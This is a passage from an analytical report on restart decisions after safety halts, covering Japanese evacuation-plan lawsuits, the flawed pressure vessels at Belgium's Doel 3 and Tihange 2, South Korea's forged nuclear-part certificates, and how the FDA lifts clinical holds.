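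Other courts have declined to follow the Mito ruling. Sixteen people living between 5 and 30 kilometres from Onagawa 2 based their whole case on the evacuation plan. The lower court required them to prove a concrete danger to their lives, and the Sendai High Court dismissed their appeal. In March 2024 the Osaka High Court rejected similar arguments about Mihama 3. In July 2026 the Kyoto District Court dismissed a suit by about 3,400 people who argued that traffic could prevent people from escaping an accident at Ohi, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Court Nixes Suit Seeking Halt of Oi Nuclear Plant* (2026).

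The main question in these cases is whether a bad evacuation plan is a danger in itself, or only if residents can also show that an accident is likely. Requiring proof of a likely accident defeats the purpose of the fifth layer, which exists in case the judgement that an accident is unlikely proves wrong. Yet no plan can guarantee a safe escape in every earthquake, so a court that treated any gap in a plan as a danger could close every plant in Japan. The Mito court did not have to decide how large a gap is too large, because most of the municipalities had no plan at all. The NRC made better emergency plans a condition of restart at Three Mile Island, whereas in Japan governors and judges must decide whether a plan is good enough.

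## Belgium's Doel 3 and Tihange 2

Most of the reactors that Japan put through a new review had no known defect, but in 2012 inspectors found thousands of flaws in the steel pressure vessels of two Belgian reactors, Doel 3, near Antwerp, and Tihange 2, near Liège. Nobody could repair the flaws, so the operator, Electrabel, had to show that the reactors were safe with the flaws in place. Belgium's regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), accepted Electrabel's argument in May 2013. Early in 2014 two test results cast doubt on that argument, and Electrabel shut both reactors again. FANC allowed a second restart in November 2015.

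### Flaws in a part that must not fail

A pressure vessel is the steel container that holds a reactor's core. The two vessels were about 13 metres high, with walls up to 20 centimetres thick, and held water at about 300°C and 155 bar, roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. In its provisional report on the flaws, FANC (2013) explained that the designers had not planned for a vessel to be replaced. They had not designed the safety systems to cope with a broken one either, because they relied on strict construction standards to make a break virtually impossible. A large crack could drain the cooling water and cause the core to melt. FANC therefore wanted Electrabel to demonstrate "with certainty" that the vessels would hold in all circumstances.

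In June 2012 inspectors used ultrasound to look for cracks just beneath the stainless steel lining of Doel 3's reactor vessel, a problem known from the French plant at Tricastin. They found none, but they picked up thousands of echoes from small flaws in the vessel wall itself. Deeper scans of the parts of the vessels around the core found 8,062 flaws at Doel 3 in July and 2,011 at Tihange 2 in September. A typical flaw was round, about 10 millimetres across and nearly parallel to the wall. That orientation makes a flaw less dangerous, because the pressure inside mainly stretches the steel along the wall, which does little to open a crack lying in the same direction.

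FANC thought the flaws were most likely hydrogen flakes, small internal cracks that form when hydrogen trapped in a large piece of steel collects as the metal cools. A Rotterdam company had forged the vessel parts in the 1970s. It had rejected another ring meant for Tihange 2 because of hydrogen flakes, so it knew of the problem and could detect it. Yet its final inspection reports for the parts it delivered did not mention flakes. FANC concluded that the factory records alone could not confirm that the flaws dated from manufacture. Establishing their origin with certainty would have required cutting up the vessels.

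### The permission of May 2013

Electrabel submitted a safety case for each reactor in December 2012. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. The company argued that the flakes had formed during manufacture and could grow only through the repeated stress of heating and cooling, by less than 2.2 percent over 40 years. It then calculated whether any flaw could start a fracture.

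For this calculation, engineers replace each flaw with a simple crack shape that encloses it, and merge flaws that are close enough to affect each other. They calculate the stress intensity (K_I) at the crack's edge during severe events, such as a leak that sends cold emergency water into the hot vessel. They compare K_I with the steel's fracture toughness (K_Ic), the stress intensity at which a crack would begin to spread. Bass, Dickson and colleagues (2015), in *ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2*, used a criterion from the American engineering code that requires K_I to stay below K_Ic/√2, so the steel must be able to withstand about 1.4 times the calculated stress intensity.

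Steel's toughness depends on its temperature. Engineers assign each steel a reference temperature, below which it tends to break suddenly under load instead of stretching, and neutrons from the core raise that reference temperature over the years. Electrabel predicted the rise with a French formula and added 50°C to cover anything unusual about the flaked zones.

Electrabel considered both reactors ready to restart immediately, and its internal SCP Review Team (2013) recommended the "immediate and safe restart" of Tihange 2. FANC disagreed. Its technical subsidiary, Bel V, saw no proof that 50°C was enough, and the inspection company AIB-Vinçotte pointed out that there were no data on how radiation affects steel with hydrogen flakes. In January 2013 FANC set 16 requirements. Electrabel had to meet 11 of them before restarting and could leave the other five until the next refuelling.

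Before the restart, Electrabel raised the pressure in each vessel to more than 110 percent of its recent maximum while acoustic sensors monitored it for cracking. New ultrasonic scans showed no change in the flaws. Because Electrabel had no flaked samples from the reactors themselves, it also tested flaked steel from VB395, part of a French steam generator that had failed its factory inspection in 2012. The reviewers used these tests and some calculations to estimate that the extra effect on the reference temperature was at most 42°C, within the 50°C allowance.

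In its May report, FANC (2013) concluded that both reactors could restart safely. Electrabel agreed to heat and cool them more slowly, and it kept Doel 3's emergency water at 30°C to reduce the shock to the steel. When the reactors restarted in June, Electrabel still had to, among other things, fully check that ultrasound measured the flakes correctly and test flaked steel after irradiation. It had therefore not fully verified either of the main inputs to its calculation, the size of the flakes and the toughness of the steel around them.

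### The test results of 2014

To check the ultrasonic method, Electrabel scanned a block of VB395, then cut it open and measured the flakes directly. In February 2014 it told FANC that the 2012 method had underestimated the size of a significant number of flakes. According to FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015), the software could overlook the parts of a flaw that reflected sound weakly. Electrabel corrected the software, made the inspection more sensitive and scanned the reactors again. The count rose by about 60 percent, to 16,196 flaws in the two vessels.

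The higher count did not mean that flaws had multiplied. When Electrabel applied the same settings to the scans from 2012 and 2014, it found no growth. FANC cautioned that the reactors had run too briefly between the two scans for the comparison to be conclusive.

The irradiation tests raised a more serious problem. Electrabel had placed samples of VB395 in a Belgian research reactor, where they absorbed a larger dose of neutrons than a vessel would in 40 years of operation. In March 2014 the samples proved much more brittle than the formula had predicted. Electrabel shut both reactors, bringing forward the refuelling stops planned for April and May. The stops should have lasted about six weeks, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs Tihange 2 restart decision*, but Tihange 2 did not restart until 14 December 2015.

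Electrabel had to find out whether VB395 was representative of the steel in the vessels or an anomaly. It ran three more irradiation campaigns and found another flaked forging to test, a German reactor part called KS02 that had failed inspection in 1971. KS02 became brittle at the predicted rate whether or not a sample contained flakes. In VB395, samples without flakes from the affected zone behaved as abnormally as samples with them, so flakes were probably not the cause. Unflaked steel from Doel 3 also behaved as predicted.

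Nobody found out why VB395 had embrittled abnormally, so nobody could rule out the same problem in the flaked zones of the vessels. Electrabel therefore assumed the worse case. It replaced the fixed 50°C allowance with a formula that depended on the neutron dose and included VB395's abnormal embrittlement, even though the company considered that material an outlier.

### Outside reviews and the second permission

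FANC split its new review into two steps: it would first decide whether Electrabel's method was sound, and only then examine the results. It appointed a board of nine specialists from seven countries to assess the question of embrittlement. FANC's *Doel 3 and Tihange 2 issue International Review Board Final Report* (2015) records that in November 2014 the board found the company's studies not yet mature enough. By April 2015 eight members had no major concerns, but the ninth still thought the safety margins might be too small. FANC partly agreed with the ninth member, told Electrabel that the formula was not yet acceptable, and approved the method only after the company had revised it.

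Professors Bogaerts of KU Leuven and MacDonald of the University of California, Berkeley, had meanwhile challenged the claim that the flakes could not grow much. They argued that hydrogen from the cooling water could collect inside the flakes and push them open. A group of Belgian scientists heard both professors and consulted three other specialists, two of whom Bogaerts had recommended. FANC then ruled out this mechanism.

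FANC also commissioned the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory to repeat the structural calculation with its own software. Bass and colleagues found that more than 99 percent of the flaws passed an initial screening. Detailed analysis left 11 that could conceivably start a brittle fracture, but only if the steel's reference temperature rose more than 80°C above the level expected at the end of the reactors' service.

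At Hamaoka, Japan's NRA had no check comparable to Oak Ridge's review. But Oak Ridge relied on Electrabel's map of the flaws, and FANC had excluded the ultrasonic method from Oak Ridge's assignment. Bel V and AIB-Vinçotte reviewed that method instead, and AIB-Vinçotte had accepted the inspection results in 2013. Oak Ridge had also done some calculations for Electrabel's original safety case.

On 12 November 2015 FANC allowed both reactors to run until they were 40 years old. Electrabel had to scan the vessels again after the next operating cycle and then at least every three years.

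### Whether the first restart came too early

FANC can fairly say that its system worked, because it had ordered the tests that revealed the problems, and Electrabel stopped the reactors before the deadline for completing the tests. The international experts who advised FANC in 2013 would have required only one more study before the restart, a calculation with the allowance raised from 50°C to 100°C, because they thought the safety case was already cautious. The later research supported the conclusion that the vessels had been strong enough all along.

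But FANC could not have known that in May 2013. By then the vessels had absorbed about 30 years of radiation. If their flaked steel had resembled VB395, it would already have been more brittle than Electrabel assumed when the reactors restarted, and a test result nine months later would have come too late to prevent that risk. FANC had asked for certainty about a component whose failure the plant could not handle, then allowed a restart without any measurement of irradiated flaked steel.

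Electrabel could only show that the flakes stayed the same size during operation by running the reactors, so that evidence had to wait until after the restart. But the irradiation tests needed only samples and a research reactor, and each campaign took about a month. If FANC had required them first, the reactors would have lost at most roughly the nine months they ran before the second halt, because the research that followed would have kept them shut anyway. Given what a broken vessel could do, FANC should have made these tests a condition of the first restart.

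### Objections from across the border

Tihange is about 71 kilometres from the German city of Aachen (DW, *German city of Aachen to sue Belgian power plant*, 2016). A serious accident could therefore have harmed people who had no vote in Belgium. Nuclear experts from Germany and the Netherlands joined FANC's working groups in 2012, but FANC did not require the groups to agree and kept the final decision for itself.

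Critics also questioned the second permission. In January 2016 the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament published comments on it, *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS*, which noted that Electrabel had called the flaws only "most likely" hydrogen flakes from manufacture. The point is fair, because the claim that the flaws were stable depended partly on their origin. But the structural calculation used the flaws' measured size and position, which did not depend on how they had formed.

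Later in 2016 the German government asked Belgium to take Tihange 2 offline until it had resolved the safety concerns, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The reactor kept running. Germany could make requests and offer expert advice, but it had no veto over a reactor that another country had licensed. Its position resembled that of the Kyoto municipalities near Japan's Takahama plant, except that Kyoto could appeal to a national government with authority over both sides.

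Opponents abroad could also sue in Belgium. The Aachen region decided unanimously to do so in February 2016, arguing that the restart broke European law. The German environment ministries in Berlin and Düsseldorf assumed that German plaintiffs would lose in Belgian courts, according to Heuking's *Nuclear Power Plant Tihange 2 in Belgium* (2016), a notice from the region's law firm. Aachen first went to the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court. In December it brought a second case in the Brussels Court of First Instance against the Belgian state, FANC and Electrabel. The cities of Maastricht in the Netherlands and Wiltz in Luxembourg joined the second case, according to Heuking's *City Region Aachen and its partners file second lawsuit against Tihange* (2016). The plaintiffs wanted the reactor shut at least until all doubts about its safety were settled.

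The Brussels court dismissed the case on 3 September 2020. The Brussels Times' *Tihange 2 nuclear reactor does not need to be shut down* reported that the plaintiffs had argued the cracks could have been found during construction. They had also accused FANC of deliberately withholding documents, but the court found no proof of this. According to World Nuclear News, the court held that FANC had acted carefully, consulted many international experts and informed the public sufficiently. It saw no evidence that the agency had put economic interests above safety.

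Like the more deferential Japanese rulings, this reasoning concerned the regulator's conduct more than whether the steel was strong enough. The case also took almost four years, more than half the time Tihange 2 had left to run after its second restart, so even a successful challenge would have come late.

A veto for neighbours would have given people in Aachen more protection, but it could also have been used to oppose nuclear power in general. DW reported that Aachen hoped to close the whole Tihange plant, although only one of its three reactors had been shut over the flakes. With a narrower right, such as seeing the full technical file and getting written answers from FANC to their regulator's objections, neighbours could have tested the evidence without setting Belgium's energy policy.

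By the time of the ruling, repeated inspections had found no new flakes and no growth in the old ones. Doel 3 closed in 2022 and Tihange 2 in 2023, in line with Belgium's 2003 nuclear phase-out law. Heuking's *Tihange 2 nuclear power plant* (2020) partly credited the lawsuit and protests for the planned closure of Tihange 2. This opposition may have discouraged an extension, but FANC had listed the same closing years in January 2013, before either restart.

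## Forged safety certificates in South Korea, 2012 to 2014

In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators found that suppliers and testers had forged documents certifying thousands of reactor parts. The reactors were already licensed to operate, so the regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC), had to decide what to do when some of the evidence behind a licence was false. Five reactors stood idle for eight weeks to nine months. All five restarted after their operator, the state-owned Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), had replaced the parts known to have false papers.

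### How a part was certified

A licence assumes that each cable, pump and valve will do its job, including in an accident. An operator cannot test everything it buys, so it relies on documents. Kim (2015), in *Nuclear Procurement System*, a master's thesis at Seoul National University, describes three kinds:

- a quality verification document, which reports on the part as manufactured, for example with a chemical analysis of its material;
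- an equipment qualification report, which records whether the part still works in the heat, pressure and radiation of an accident, or in an earthquake;
- a commercial-grade dedication, a set of extra checks that allows an ordinary industrial part to do a safety-related job.

KHNP bought parts by tender. The winning supplier made the part, hired an outside body to test it, and delivered it with the documents. The testing body therefore worked for the company with the most to lose from a failed test. As many as 2,500 bodies competed to issue quality verification documents, which let suppliers pressure them. Only one domestic body handled commercial-grade dedication, so suppliers waited longer for its approval.

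Suppliers were also short of time. KHNP had cut its planned maintenance periods, and its tenders ran as much as five weeks late while delivery dates stayed the same. A supplier whose part failed a test might have had no time to make another. Most forgers reused an old report or altered a test result.

### Small parts at Yeonggwang

On 5 November 2012 the government announced that eight suppliers had forged about 60 quality certificates, covering 7,682 parts delivered since 2003, mostly cheap items such as fuses, switches and cooling fans. An official quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks at South Korean nuclear plant raise safety concerns* said that 98.4 percent of the parts were for the Yeonggwang plant, since renamed Hanbit. Hanbit units 5 and 6 had most of the parts and shut down immediately. KHNP replaced the parts at three other reactors while they kept running.

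The NSSC's deputy director had promised to shut every reactor in which investigators found improper parts. But according to Deccan Herald's *Fake papers cleared N-plant parts in S Korea*, the commission soon found nearly 1,000 more parts with fake certificates from two other firms and still let the remaining reactors run. State auditors then found another 87 forged documents. A KHNP source said the parts these documents covered, including pumps and diesel-engine cylinder heads, had no direct role in the nuclear process.

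That reasoning is sound for a part whose failure cannot affect safety, but it depends on classifying the part correctly. Diesel engines, for instance, drive a nuclear plant's emergency generators. In February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor had lost all power for almost 12 minutes, partly because one emergency diesel generator failed to start while the other was under maintenance.

The NSSC allowed unit 5 to restart on 31 December and unit 6 on 2 January, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean units restart after probe* (2013). By then its count of parts supplied under fake warranties over ten years had risen to 13,794, of which KHNP had installed 6,494. The commission confirmed that KHNP had replaced all the substandard parts and that the necessary safety checks were complete.

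### Control cables at Shin-Kori and Shin-Wolsong

After the first scandal, the authorities set up a whistleblower channel. Business Standard (2013) reported that tips from this channel led investigators to a more dangerous forgery. On 28 May 2013, the NSSC announced that test reports for safety-related control cables at four reactors were partly false, and that the original reports showed the cables had failed.

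According to the director of the Shin-Kori plant, 도 (2014), in *신고리 1, 2호기 재가동의 의의와 경위 및 향후 계획*, the cables operated valves inside the reactor building or showed the control room how far each valve had opened. Each reactor had 90 of these cables, about 6 kilometres in all, connected to 68 valves. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water, hot steam and radiation fill the building. Cables that fail in those conditions could leave operators unable to move a valve, or unaware that it had not moved.

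*Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea's nuclear mafia* (2020), published in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, quotes Philip Andrews-Speed of the National University of Singapore, who describes the forgery in detail. In 2004 KHNP decided to buy such cable from a Korean company for the first time, and chose JS Cable. JS Cable hired a Korean tester, Saehan TEP, which could not simulate a loss-of-coolant accident and passed that work to a Canadian laboratory. Only one of the first six samples passed. JS Cable sent six more and two passed, but those two had not first been exposed to radiation, as the test required, so only one of the 12 samples had properly passed.

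KHNP then told KEPCO E&C, the state-controlled company that designs South Korea's reactors, to make the results acceptable. KEPCO E&C, Saehan TEP and JS Cable agreed to alter the Canadian reports so that every sample passed. When the scandal broke, the NSSC's chairman had said that an employee of the Korean tester changed the result. If Andrews-Speed is right, KHNP and KEPCO E&C were involved too, and KHNP would not have caught the forgery by checking incoming documents more carefully.

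### The order to replace the cables

The NSSC ordered the shutdown of Shin-Kori 2 and Shin-Wolsong 1. It kept Shin-Kori 1 shut, although the reactor had just finished routine maintenance, and refused to let the newly built Shin-Wolsong 2 start. None of the four reactors could run until KHNP had replaced the cables, which the commission expected to take about four months.

The order came just before summer, when ten of the country's 23 reactors were offline. According to World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors*, the government had expected 80,000 megawatts of supply to meet a summer peak of 79,000. It now expected only about 77,000 megawatts of supply and was considering rolling blackouts. The three halted reactors could supply about 1,000 megawatts each, enough to close the gap, but they stayed shut all summer while the power industry burned more gas and diesel.

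The commission considered the cables important because its own analysis had concluded that they could not be relied on in an accident. It applied the same distinction between important and unimportant parts across the country. By August, investigators had found questionable parts in 14 reactors, but the authorities had closed only the three where those parts were important, according to The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013).

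KHNP could also keep a part with false papers if it passed a retest. At Shin-Kori 3 and 4, which were still under construction, KHNP retested JS Cable's cables, but they failed. The government then delayed both reactors by up to a year so that KHNP could install cable from an American company, as World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups* reported.

KHNP chose another Korean manufacturer, LS Cable, to supply new cable for the halted reactors. The industry standard required no further testing because the cable was equivalent to a type that had already qualified, but KHNP had it tested anyway. A laboratory used radiation and heat to age samples by the equivalent of 40 years, exposed them to the radiation dose of an accident, and then held them in simulated accident conditions for five days. The insulation had to keep an electrical resistance of at least 1 megohm at each stage.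 An inspector attended, which was a sensible precaution because the previous cable's results had been altered after the test.

The NSSC approved the new cables in November, according to NS Energy's *KHNP secures approval from South Korea to restart Hanbit No.2 reactor* (2013). Workers installed them and checked that the valves opened and closed, and KHNP invited local residents to watch. *Regulator Approves Restart Of South Korean Reactors* (Dalton, 2014) reported on 3 January that the commission had approved the restart of all three reactors.

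| Reactor | Went offline | Cleared or restarted | Time offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeonggwang 5 | November 2012 | cleared 31 December 2012 | about 8 weeks |
| Yeonggwang 6 | November 2012 | cleared 2 January 2013 | about 8 weeks |
| Shin-Kori 1 | 8 April 2013 | restarted 4 January 2014 | 272 days |
| Shin-Kori 2 | 29 May 2013 | restarted 11 January 2014 | 228 days |
| Shin-Wolsong 1 | May 2013 | restarted January 2014 | about 7 months |

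The reactors would have been shut for some of that time anyway. Shin-Kori 1's planned maintenance took 35 days, and Shin-Kori 2 was about to begin a 52-day shutdown. Excluding those periods, the cable problem kept the two reactors offline for roughly 237 and 176 days. A parliamentary audit put the losses from shutdowns caused by the scandal at 10 trillion won, about $9.5 billion, according to The Diplomat's *The Repercussions of South Korea's Pro-Nuclear Energy Policy* (2015).

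### How many other documents were false

Investigators also went through the records of parts bought over the previous ten years. Kim gives the results as they stood in 2014:

| Documents | Reviewed | Forged | Could not be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality documents for replacement parts, 20 operating reactors | 21,681 | 247 | 408 |
| Quality documents, Shin-Kori 1 and 2 and Shin-Wolsong 1 | 109,558 | 1,178 | 14,746 |
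| Quality documents, five reactors under construction | 163,696 | 800 | 45,678 |
| Equipment qualification reports, all 28 reactors | 2,699 | 62 | not given |

Less than 1 percent of the quality documents were forged, but investigators could not verify another 21 percent. Forgery was more common in the qualification reports, at 2.3 percent. Among those covering accident conditions other than earthquakes, 33 of 501 (6.6 percent) were forged. The overall rate therefore understates the problem for the parts that matter most in an accident.

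Investigators later resolved most of the uncertain cases. Green (2017), in *South Korea's 'nuclear mafia'*, cites figures from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, the NSSC's technical arm, showing 2,114 forged test reports and 3,408 that the institute still could not judge. KHNP replaced more than 7,500 parts. But the review of the 20 older reactors' quality documents covered only replacement parts, and some forged qualification reports dated back to 1996, so the review could have missed an older part with false papers.

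### Whether replacing the parts was enough

The NSSC's standard for restart was to fix the specific cause of the shutdown. This dealt with the known danger, since the new cables had passed the test that the old ones failed. Investigators also found that only a small share of the documents they could check were forged, which was evidence that most parts matched their documentation.

But a forged certificate also casts doubt on whoever issued and accepted it. The NSSC cleared Yeonggwang 5 and 6 at the start of January 2013, while Shin-Kori 2 and Shin-Wolsong 1 ran for almost five more months with cables that had failed their tests. Replacing fuses at Yeonggwang could not have revealed the cable problem elsewhere. The whistleblower channel revealed it, and was the most useful reform to follow the first scandal, but the restart had not depended on it.

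Investigators can catch an altered report by comparing it with the laboratory's original, but only retesting the part can reveal a test that the laboratory skipped or did badly.

The strongest defence of the NSSC is that every reactor in the country had bought parts through the same system. If restart had required a trustworthy system, then to be consistent the commission would have had to shut all 23 reactors, which supplied about a third of South Korea's electricity, until parliament and the industry had reformed that system. A less drastic option was to have an independent laboratory retest a random sample of safety-related parts from the three reactors during the seven months they were shut. KHNP would have needed spares for tests that destroy the part, but a good result would have supported the thousands of documents that nobody could verify.

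By October 2013 prosecutors had also indicted 100 people in the forgery scandal, including a former chief executive of KHNP, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. Courts eventually sentenced 68 people to a total of 253 years in prison, according to an excerpt in Law in Action's *From Nuclear Powerhouse to Nuclear Mafia*. An adviser at JS Cable received ten years.

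The companies paid much less than the damage they caused. KHNP sued JS Cable and others for about 400 billion won over Shin-Kori 3 and 4. According to Baek's *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts*, the courts recognised about 100 billion won of losses but awarded only 13.5 billion, because the supply contract capped liability at the contract's value, even for deliberate wrongdoing. The parliamentary audit found that KEPCO E&C had rehired some of the officials it had dismissed, whereas at Three Mile Island the NRC had barred the people linked to falsified leak-rate records from responsible posts.

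### Reforms and relapses

Observers disagree about how much the law was to blame. Kim found that the rules already required the regulator to inspect suppliers and certifiers, and blamed a shortage of staff and the certifiers' lack of independence. Andrews-Speed argued that before a 2014 amendment, the nuclear safety act did not cover standards for parts, which left KHNP to supervise its own suppliers. Both can be right if the regulator had a duty to inspect but no clear standard to enforce.

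The reforms gave the NSSC more power and required companies throughout the supply chain to report problems. The government also hired the British firm Lloyd's Register to review safety certificates for two years (Finlayson, 2013, *South Korea Selects Lloyd's Register to Review Possible Forged Nuclear Certificates*). As an outside reviewer, Lloyd's Register had less to lose from finding problems than KHNP or its designer did.

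The government had pledged a ten-year ban on suppliers that falsified documents, but KHNP excluded them for only six months. KHNP provided 60 percent of the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety's budget. Andrews-Speed noted that the government had lowered the rank of the NSSC's chair in 2013 and that the commission needed other ministries' approval to issue regulations.

Fake certificates turned up again within months of the restarts. In June 2014 a ministry audit found seven, covering five kinds of safety-related parts, according to Eco-Business' *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants*. A Korea Times editorial put the total at 39 certificates from 24 companies. The ministry said KHNP could replace the parts without stopping any reactor. More worryingly, six state-designated certifiers had skipped required tests and made up results. They faced suspensions of up to three months.

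The whistleblower reforms were still in effect in December 2025, when the commission rewarded people for nine reports of safety violations, including an operating error with a plant's circuit breakers that had gone unreported, according to the NSSC's *Total of 26 million Won Will Be Given to Reporters* (2025). The same month it fined KHNP 10.45 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *Nuclear Safety Committee Imposes 10.45 Billion Won Fine on KHNP* (2025). Most of the fine was for installing anchors that did not meet technical standards at six reactors. The commission did not accuse anyone of forging the anchors' paperwork, but substandard parts had again reached reactors despite the checks meant to keep them out.

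## How the FDA lifts full and partial clinical holds

The FDA, the US drug regulator, imposes hundreds of clinical holds a year, so lifting them is routine work with forms, deadlines and designated officials. A trial's sponsor mostly has to fix the problems that the FDA identified, as the reactor operator did in South Korea after forged certificates idled five reactors. But FDA reviewers can add new problems, and outsiders rarely see the list of problems or the reasons for lifting a hold.

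### From the first call to the hold letter

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), usually cited as 21 CFR 312.42, lists the grounds for a hold. They include unreasonable risk, unqualified investigators, missing safety information and a misleading investigator brochure, the document that tells the doctors running a trial what is known about the drug. The FDA can also place a hold on a trial for a life-threatening disease if it excludes men or women who could have children out of concern that the drug might harm their fertility or offspring. All these grounds apply to both early and late trials, and the FDA can also place a hold on a late trial if its design is clearly deficient.

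The FDA can also hold a study that lacks the controls needed for reliable evidence if the study is drawing patients away from a better-designed trial, or if another experimental drug offers the same patients a better balance of benefit and risk. In both cases the agency ordinarily intends to stop only new enrolment. These holds protect the quality of research as much as the people in the study, so not every clinical hold is strictly a safety halt.

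Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, FDA staff must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold. This resolves most potential holds, especially those over inadequate patient monitoring, according to the FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000). But with a new application, staff have only 30 days before the trial can begin. The FDA's biologics centre, which handles vaccines and gene and cell therapies, aims to send its questions by day 21, according to the FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026). Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) that questions may start on day 29. He added that some trials go through several rounds of questions and never come off hold.

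If the talks fail, the FDA can impose the hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing, but the sponsor has to start planning before then. *Clinical Holds* (2020), advice to companies from the law firm Goodwin, recommends learning as much as possible from the first call, because the company must quickly decide what to tell trial sites and business partners. The FDA's biologics centre may offer a follow-up call, but only to clarify its reasons, not for the sponsor to dispute them.

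The hold letter must give specific reasons and the steps the sponsor should take. Reviewers can include other criticisms if they label them as separate from the hold. This is useful because it keeps reviewers from making every improvement they would like a condition for restarting.

Even so, a sponsor may not learn exactly what is wrong. Some sponsors rely on another company's confidential information, which that company has given the FDA in a "master file". If the problem is in that file, the FDA's biologics staff tell the sponsor only the general subject of the problem and send the details to the file's owner. The sponsor then has to wait for the owner to answer the FDA and confirm in a signed letter that it has done so.

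### The complete response

To get a hold lifted, the sponsor submits a complete response, with those words in large bold letters at the top of the cover letter. The FDA's drug centre oversees most conventional medicines. Its staff manual, *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), defines a response as complete if it addresses every deficiency in the hold letter, even if reviewers later find some of the answers unconvincing. The biologics centre considers whether the response is adequate for a decision, which gives its staff more room to turn a submission away before a full review.

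The FDA's 30 days to answer begin only when it receives a complete response to the hold. The drug centre must tell a sponsor within 14 days if something is missing, while the biologics centre gives itself up to 30. A sponsor that sends an incomplete response can therefore lose a month before the 30-day review even begins. Sending extra evidence during the review can also cause delay, because reviewers may either consider it in the time remaining or start a new 30-day period.

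Congress created the 30-day deadline in 1997. The FDA added it to its regulations in *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998), which also deleted a sentence that had let some trials resume without notice from the agency once the sponsor had made a correction. Every hold now requires an agency decision to end it. The FDA's reason for the deletion was that a problem the sponsor could safely fix alone did not need a hold.

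A new trial can therefore begin if the FDA does not respond, but a held trial cannot resume that way. Reviewers who expect to miss the 30-day deadline must phone the sponsor to discuss their progress, and the drug centre's staff must also record the reason for the delay. From 1999 to 2002, the agency aimed to answer at least 90 percent of complete responses on time.

This arrangement makes sponsors and patients bear the consequences of the FDA's delays. An automatic restart on day 30 would give the agency a stronger reason to hurry, but it could also put people back on a dangerous drug because a reviewer was overworked. The FDA has already found a specific reason for concern about a held trial, so it makes sense to treat the agency's silence about that trial differently from its silence about a new one.

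After its review, the FDA can lift the hold, replace it with a partial hold, or continue it. It may continue a hold because the response did not resolve the original deficiencies or because reviewers found new ones in the response. The standard is therefore somewhat broader than fixing the original problems, and a sponsor that fixes them all may still not be allowed to restart. It would be hard to defend ignoring a new danger because the first letter didn't mention it, but sponsors have reason to worry that reviewers will keep raising new questions.

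At the drug centre, the director of the responsible division, or an acting director, makes the decision and cannot delegate it further. Reviewers write recommendations, and a team leader who disagrees must record why. At the biologics centre, the director of the clinical division decides and signs. In both centres, the office that imposed the hold usually decides whether to end it. Its staff already know the evidence, which saves time, but they may be slow to conclude that their own hold was unnecessary.

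A sponsor that disputes the FDA's reasons can appeal above the division through the agency's formal dispute resolution process. If the sponsor does nothing, the application may become inactive after a year. The FDA can also terminate an application, after which the sponsor must end its trials and recall or dispose of any unused drug. The agency normally has to propose termination and let the sponsor respond first, whereas a hold takes effect immediately.

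### How many holds there are, and how long they last

In fiscal year 2013 the drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the first 30 days. Chemistry and manufacturing problems were the most common reason, followed by clinical problems and then animal toxicology. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. The rates and reasons were similar for rare and common diseases, and for companies and academic researchers.

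The figures for cancer drugs are similar. The FDA put on hold 75 of the 956 products (about 8 percent) in applications submitted from 2014 to 2017, according to an FDA analysis summarised by the investment blog Awesome Capital (2024). Two thirds of those holds came before the first human trial had begun, usually over safety, the planned doses or which patients could join. Both samples are therefore better evidence about permission to start a trial than about restarting one after someone has been hurt.

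Hold rates at the biologics centre have been higher but have fallen quickly. The centre held 26 percent of applications in fiscal 2021, 22 percent in 2022, 13 percent in 2023 and 8.4 percent by the third quarter of fiscal 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). The official, Christopher Joneckis, attributed the fall to earlier meetings with sponsors, new procedures for imposing holds and better staff training. If he is right, a conversation could have solved the problems behind many of the earlier holds. Members of Congress had made that complaint in 2023, when the centre's director, Peter Marks, blamed inexperienced sponsors, incomplete applications and his staff's workload.

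Published totals for FDA clinical holds differ widely. The Wall Street Journal counted an average of 664 a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 in the preceding years, and 747 in 2022 by mid-December, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023). Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported 380 at the drug centre in fiscal 2022 and 115 at the biologics centre in calendar 2022, a total of 495. The different reporting periods cannot plausibly explain a gap of about 250, but one count may include repeated or continued holds that the other leaves out.

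Applications have also increased, so more holds do not prove that the FDA has become stricter. The Journal found that holds rose 66 percent between 2014 and 2021 while applications rose 43 percent, which means that holds per application rose about 16 percent.

Evidence on how long holds last is thinner. Awesome Capital cites a sample of 33 holds on gene and cell therapies, of which the FDA had lifted 80 percent, with an average duration of 6.2 months. Pink Sheet gives dates for several individual holds:

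| Treatment and disease | Hold imposed | Hold lifted | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| IkT-148009, Parkinson's disease | November 2022 | January 2023 | 2 months |
| IkT-148009, multiple system atrophy | November 2022 | March 2023 | 4 months |
| Magrolimab with azacitidine, two blood disorders (partial) | January 2022 | April 2022 | 3 months |
| AT845, Pompe disease | June 2022 | January 2023 | 7 months |
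| Lovo-cel, sickle cell disease (partial) | December 2021 | December 2022 | 12 months |

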